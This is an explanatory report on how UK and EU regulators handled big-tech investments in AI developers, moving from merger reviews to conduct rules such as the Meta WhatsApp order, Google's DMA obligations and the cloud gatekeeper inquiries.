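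A stronger objection to the thresholds is that they kept the CMA from reviewing Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic, one of the world's leading model developers, because Anthropic did not yet sell enough in the UK. Such a developer may grow quickly, but by the time it is large enough to qualify, the four months may well have passed. Something close to that happened with OpenAI, which sold nothing in the UK when Microsoft gained influence over it and was one of the most important companies in the industry by the time the CMA looked at it again.

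The hybrid test might have closed part of this gap. Amazon is one of the largest cloud providers in the UK, so it might well have had the required 33% share. If so, its deal with Anthropic would have qualified on size. The CMA would still have needed to find material influence, and Amazon consistently denied having any. When the CMA launched its formal inquiry in August 2024, Amazon was "disappointed" and said the deal raised no competition concerns, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s CMA Launches Merger Inquiry Into Amazon Partnership With Anthropic*. After the Google decision, Anthropic insisted in a statement carried by the East Anglian Daily Times that it was an independent company.

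Others thought the CMA had gone too far by looking at such deals. The regulatory news service MLex, in *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers*, called the grounds for suspecting influence over Mistral "threadbare at best". It considered the dependency test so vague that it could cast doubt on almost any investment by a large technology company in an AI developer, and warned that investors might hold back. Microsoft also argued that new AI companies need investment and partnerships, according to Neowin's *Microsoft's partnership with AI startup Mistral avoids probe by UK's CMA*.

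MLex was right that the test is hard to predict. A developer cannot tell when buying computing from one company becomes dependence as easily as it can work out its turnover. There is less support for the fear that the test would deter investment. Microsoft put more money into OpenAI in October 2024 while the CMA was still investigating the two companies, though smaller investors might behave differently.

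### Changes to the UK test since 2025

The government has sided with those who wanted more certainty. The CMA revised its guidance on jurisdiction in October 2025, which clarified some concepts, according to Conventus Law. In January 2026 ministers proposed changing the legislation, in a consultation that ran until 31 March.

A&O Shearman's *UK antitrust regime set for further reform as government pushes growth agenda* explains that the proposals would require the CMA to assess material influence and de facto control against a closed list of factors, whereas it can now consider anything relevant. To measure share of supply, the CMA could use only value, cost, price, quantity, capacity or number of workers, and would lose its power to choose some other criterion "of whatever nature".

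The proposed list for material influence may change less than it appears to. It includes "commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements", which is broad enough to cover an exclusive computing contract, and access to confidential strategic information, which many passive investors have. Macfarlanes' *Refining the UK competition regime* concluded that the CMA would still have had grounds for its AI partnership inquiries.

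The limits on share of supply could matter more. In the Inflection case, the CMA relied on website visits, which the list does not name. The CMA could argue that visits measure quantity, particularly for a chatbot that people use for free, but a company in Microsoft's position would have a new ground for challenging it.

The plans moved forward on 13 May 2026, when the UK Government's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) included a Competition Reform Bill. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead*, the summary of the Bill confirmed the general direction of the January proposals. But the government had not yet published its formal response to the consultation, and the closed list for material influence was still a proposal.

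## Why did regulators turn from merger rules to conduct rules?

Merger rules did not cover most of what worried regulators about AI. The European Commission can review a deal as a merger only if one company gains control of another, and in June 2024 it concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. Conduct rules can deal with a company that shuts out rivals through an exclusive contract or by keeping their products off a popular app. By late 2026 the Commission and the CMA had used such rules to issue binding orders to Meta and Google, though none of these orders concerned an AI partnership.

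### The EU merger test

On 9 January 2024, a month after the CMA opened its own inquiry, the Commission announced that it was checking whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI under the EU Merger Regulation. Microsoft maintained that it did not own any portion of OpenAI (BusinessLIVE, 2024).

This did not settle the matter, because the EU test depends on control rather than ownership. A company controls another if it can exercise decisive influence over it on a lasting basis, whether through shares, contracts or other means. Usually it must be able to decide, or at least veto, main strategic choices such as the budget, the business plan and the appointment of senior managers.

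Harbour, the invented cloud company, has 18% of the votes in the start-up Wren and one of its nine board seats. If Harbour could also veto Wren's budget and business plan, it might well have control under EU law despite its small stake. If it could only give advice that Wren's founders usually followed, it would not have control, though the CMA might still find material influence.

Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, said in a speech on 28 June 2024 that after "a thorough review" the Commission had concluded that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI (reposted by IEU Monitoring, 2024). Microsoft's new investment agreement in January 2023 and Sam Altman's dismissal and return that November had prompted the review.

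Vestager did not explain what evidence led to this conclusion. The CMA's March 2025 decision is probably the best public guide, although it applied a different law. The modest formal rights the CMA described are also evidence against decisive influence. EU merger law has no equivalent of the UK's lower category, material influence.

Malloch, Green and Rudra, of the law firm Linklaters, wrote in July 2026 that the EU and UK reviews of AI partnerships had all ended in "unconditional clearance". This overstates the outcome for OpenAI, because the Commission, like the CMA, did not go beyond the question of control.

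The Commission also looked at Microsoft's agreement with Mistral, which the companies announced in February 2024. Mistral had lobbied for lighter rules on foundation models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and had presented itself as a European challenger to the American companies. Some members of the European Parliament now suspected that its lobbying had also served Microsoft.

Mistral had its own commercial reasons to want lighter rules, though the suspicion is understandable. Shared lobbying interests do not amount to control, and Microsoft's stake was tiny. The Commission does not appear to have opened a merger case.

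### Vestager's change of approach

In the same June speech, Vestager said that the Commission would continue to examine Microsoft and OpenAI under the EU's antitrust rules, which govern companies' conduct. ABC News described this as taking "another tack", but the Commission had already sent formal antitrust questions to several companies in March, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and TikTok. In January, the law firm Bristows had pointed out that the Commission might turn to Article 101, the EU's ban on anti-competitive agreements, even if it lacked the power to review a merger.

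The Commission now wanted to know whether exclusivity clauses between Microsoft and OpenAI harmed competitors. Such a clause might do so between Harbour and Wren even if Harbour does not control Wren. Suppose that AI developers together spend £1 billion a year on renting chips. Quay, a new cloud company, needs £400 million a year in orders to pay for a data centre large enough to train big models. Wren spends £350 million, all of it with Harbour because of their six-year contract, and another developer has promised its £300 million to a second large cloud company. Even if Quay won all of the remaining £350 million, it would lose money, so it does not build the data centre, and developers have one fewer supplier to bargain with.

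Harbour never chose Wren's products, prices or managers, so merger rules would not apply. Under Article 101, the Commission could examine how long the contract lasts and how much of the market similar contracts tie up. It would also have to consider Harbour's likely defence that it would not have bought so many chips for Wren without six years of guaranteed orders.

Stolton (2024) noted in *The EU plans to grill Microsoft rivals about the $13 billion* that merger reviews have strict deadlines and often end in negotiated remedies, while a company that breaks the conduct rules can be fined up to 10% of its revenue. Conduct cases have no legal deadline, however, and the exclusivity questions do not appear to have led to a formal case. Microsoft loosened its hold on OpenAI's computing in January 2025, which removed part of the reason to bring one.

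Vestager also announced questions about Google's deal with Samsung to pre-install Gemini Nano, the smallest Gemini model, on some Samsung devices. She was concerned that smaller developers might be unable to reach users if large companies and their preferred partners controlled the devices. This inquiry does not seem to have produced a formal case either, although the Commission later addressed a related problem in rules it imposed on Android, Google's phone operating system.

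Vestager still relied on merger control for acqui-hires. She promised that such deals would not "slip through" if they basically amounted to a merger, and gave Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff as an example. Seven EU countries asked the Commission to review that deal, which fell below the EU's turnover thresholds. In September 2024, the EU's highest court ruled in an unrelated case that countries could not refer deals that they had no power to review themselves. The seven withdrew their requests, and the Commission dropped the matter. It had concluded that the hiring amounted to a merger, but it lacked the jurisdiction to review it.

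In their July 2026 survey, Malloch and colleagues described the merger reviews of AI partnerships as finished and named no newer deal under review in the EU or UK.

### What the companies argued

The European Commission asked businesses and experts for their views in early 2024 and received about 120 contributions on generative AI. Most came from companies or their representatives, according to a policy brief by Commission staff. Much of this evidence therefore came from businesses with an interest in the result.

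Microsoft argued that Google alone had everything it needed, from its own chips to a mobile app store, and that everyone else had to form partnerships to compete. Google replied that the Commission should look at companies with a history of locking in customers, fairly obviously meaning Microsoft.

Microsoft had a point, and Vestager said the Commission generally considered such deals good for competition. That argument supports partnerships but doesn't justify making them exclusive, and Microsoft's own deal with Mistral shows that they can work without exclusivity.

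In June 2024 OpenAI welcomed the Commission's conclusion on control, according to Silicon UK's *EU Focuses On Microsoft-OpenAI Deal In New Probe*. But in 2025 it complained to the Commission about the power of large platforms, including Microsoft, its largest backer. By then the two companies were competing for many of the same customers, so OpenAI had an interest in rules that would restrain Microsoft. The complaint is some evidence that the partnership had not removed the rivalry between them, but not that the exclusivity terms broke the law.

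### Binding orders and open cases

From late 2025 the Commission concentrated on how large companies treat rival AI products, especially where those products reach users. It used both the ban on abuse of dominance and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law with a fixed list of duties for large platforms that the Commission designates as "gatekeepers". Once it has designated a company for a particular service, it need not prove dominance in each case. The CMA has a similar digital markets regime, and it also enforces consumer law. This was the position in early December 2026:

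| Subject | Regulator and rules | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Rival AI assistants on WhatsApp | Commission, abuse of dominance | Temporary order binding; main case open |
| Google's use of publishers' and YouTube content for AI | Commission, abuse of dominance | Open |
| Rival AI assistants on Android, and Google's search data | Commission, DMA | Binding decisions |
| Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services | Commission, DMA | Preliminary view; designation unconfirmed |
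| Publishers' content in Google's AI search features | CMA, digital markets regime | Binding requirement |
| Meta's Muse agent | CMA, consumer protection | Discussions; no order |

The WhatsApp case began on 15 October 2025, when Meta banned other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from the interface that businesses use to connect their systems to WhatsApp. That left only its own assistant, Meta AI. The European Commission opened an investigation in December. In March 2026 Meta let rivals back in for a fee, but the Commission thought the fee had much the same effect as the ban. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026).

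The Commission could make this order without proving an abuse, as long as it found a breach "at first sight" and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. It had used this power only once before under the current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom. Teresa Ribera, who succeeded Vestager as competition chief, argued that in fast-moving markets "competition can be lost long before a final decision is adopted".

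Meta said it would appeal. It objected that OpenAI and other very large companies would get a paid product for free, according to Chan (2026) in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*. This is a reasonable complaint about the price, since free access for a company of OpenAI's size is hard to defend as help for newcomers, but it is a weaker argument against the order as a whole because smaller developers had lost access too. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's claims that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified the ban.

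The order can last until June 2029, and Ribera (2026) hoped to decide the main case before then. The Commission could still find that Meta had broken no law, but Meta would by then have given rivals free access for up to three years.

Google's binding obligations came under the DMA, in decisions that Euronews' *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services* (2026) reported on 16 July. By July 2027, Google must give rival assistants access to Android's hardware and software features that is as effective as its own Gemini assistant's. This access could matter as much as model quality. If only Gemini could answer a spoken command while the phone was locked, many people would use Gemini even if they preferred another assistant. From January 2027, Google must also share anonymised search data with competing search engines and AI chatbots on fair terms.

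The Commission's other Google case was still open. It concerns AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its ordinary search results. Publishers complain that readers who get an answer from the summary no longer visit their sites. The Commission is examining whether Google used publishers' work on unfair terms, without payment or a real chance to refuse, and whether it disadvantaged rival developers by giving its own models privileged access to this material and to YouTube videos.

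Ribera acknowledged parts of this case could have gone ahead under the DMA, but thought the older ban on abuse was "much more effective" because it covered the conduct as a whole. Yet the EU had passed the DMA partly because abuse cases took too long, as Malloch and colleagues pointed out.

The CMA imposed a binding rule on the same subject sooner. Under its digital markets regime, it can write rules for a company once it has designated that company as having "strategic market status" in a particular activity. In June 2026 it required Google to let publishers stop its AI features from using their content. Google announced an opt-out the same day, which it plans to offer worldwide. The Commission then sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether they would use it (The Express Tribune, *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out*, 2026).

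Under Google's proposal, opting out wouldn't lower a publisher's place in ordinary search results, but publishers will probably use the opt-out only if they believe this. Some were still pressing the Commission in the autumn. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* that the five groups submitted evidence from the July launch of AI Overviews in France.

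### The cloud inquiries

The Commission's cloud inquiries come closest to the original concern about partnerships. In November 2025 it began investigating whether Amazon Web Services and Microsoft's Azure should be gatekeepers under the DMA. Neither met the law's numerical thresholds, but the Commission can also designate a service for its importance and entrenched position. In June 2026 it took the preliminary view that it should designate both.

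One of the European Commission's reasons for its preliminary position on Amazon and Microsoft was that the two companies' AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor" in customers' choice of cloud provider, according to *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026). If a bank can get Wren's models only from Harbour, it has a reason to move the rest of its computing there too. The Commission can take this into account without deciding whether Harbour controls Wren.

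The Commission did not propose to designate Google's cloud service. Amazon and Microsoft run the two largest cloud services in the EU, and TechSpot noted that they have an outsized influence on the European cloud market, unlike Google.

Stan (2026) writes in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* that an October Bloomberg report pointed to a decision in November. By 6 December the Commission had still not confirmed a decision, although Reuters had reported, citing two unnamed sources, that it would designate AWS and Azure as gatekeepers (Pritchard, 2026, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*). After designation, the companies would have six months to comply.

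Designation might not be enough to deal with restrictive contracts. In a third inquiry, the Commission is examining whether the DMA's existing duties suit cloud services. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the inquiry covers practices including bundling, unbalanced contract terms and poor compatibility between providers.

### Consumer protection and Meta's Muse

Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent that can carry out tasks for its user, in the UK on 24 November 2026. The CMA (2026) published a statement that day under consumer protection law rather than competition law. It was concerned with whether Meta described the agent honestly, gave users easy control over what it could do and offered them fair terms, and it would have had the same concerns about a start-up with no market power.

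Meta had told the CMA about the launch several weeks earlier and changed its terms and conditions after discussing them with the regulator. The CMA considered the new terms fairer, but did not declare the product lawful and said it would keep reviewing how Muse worked in practice. These discussions may spare users some unfair terms, but they don't help rival agents reach those users.
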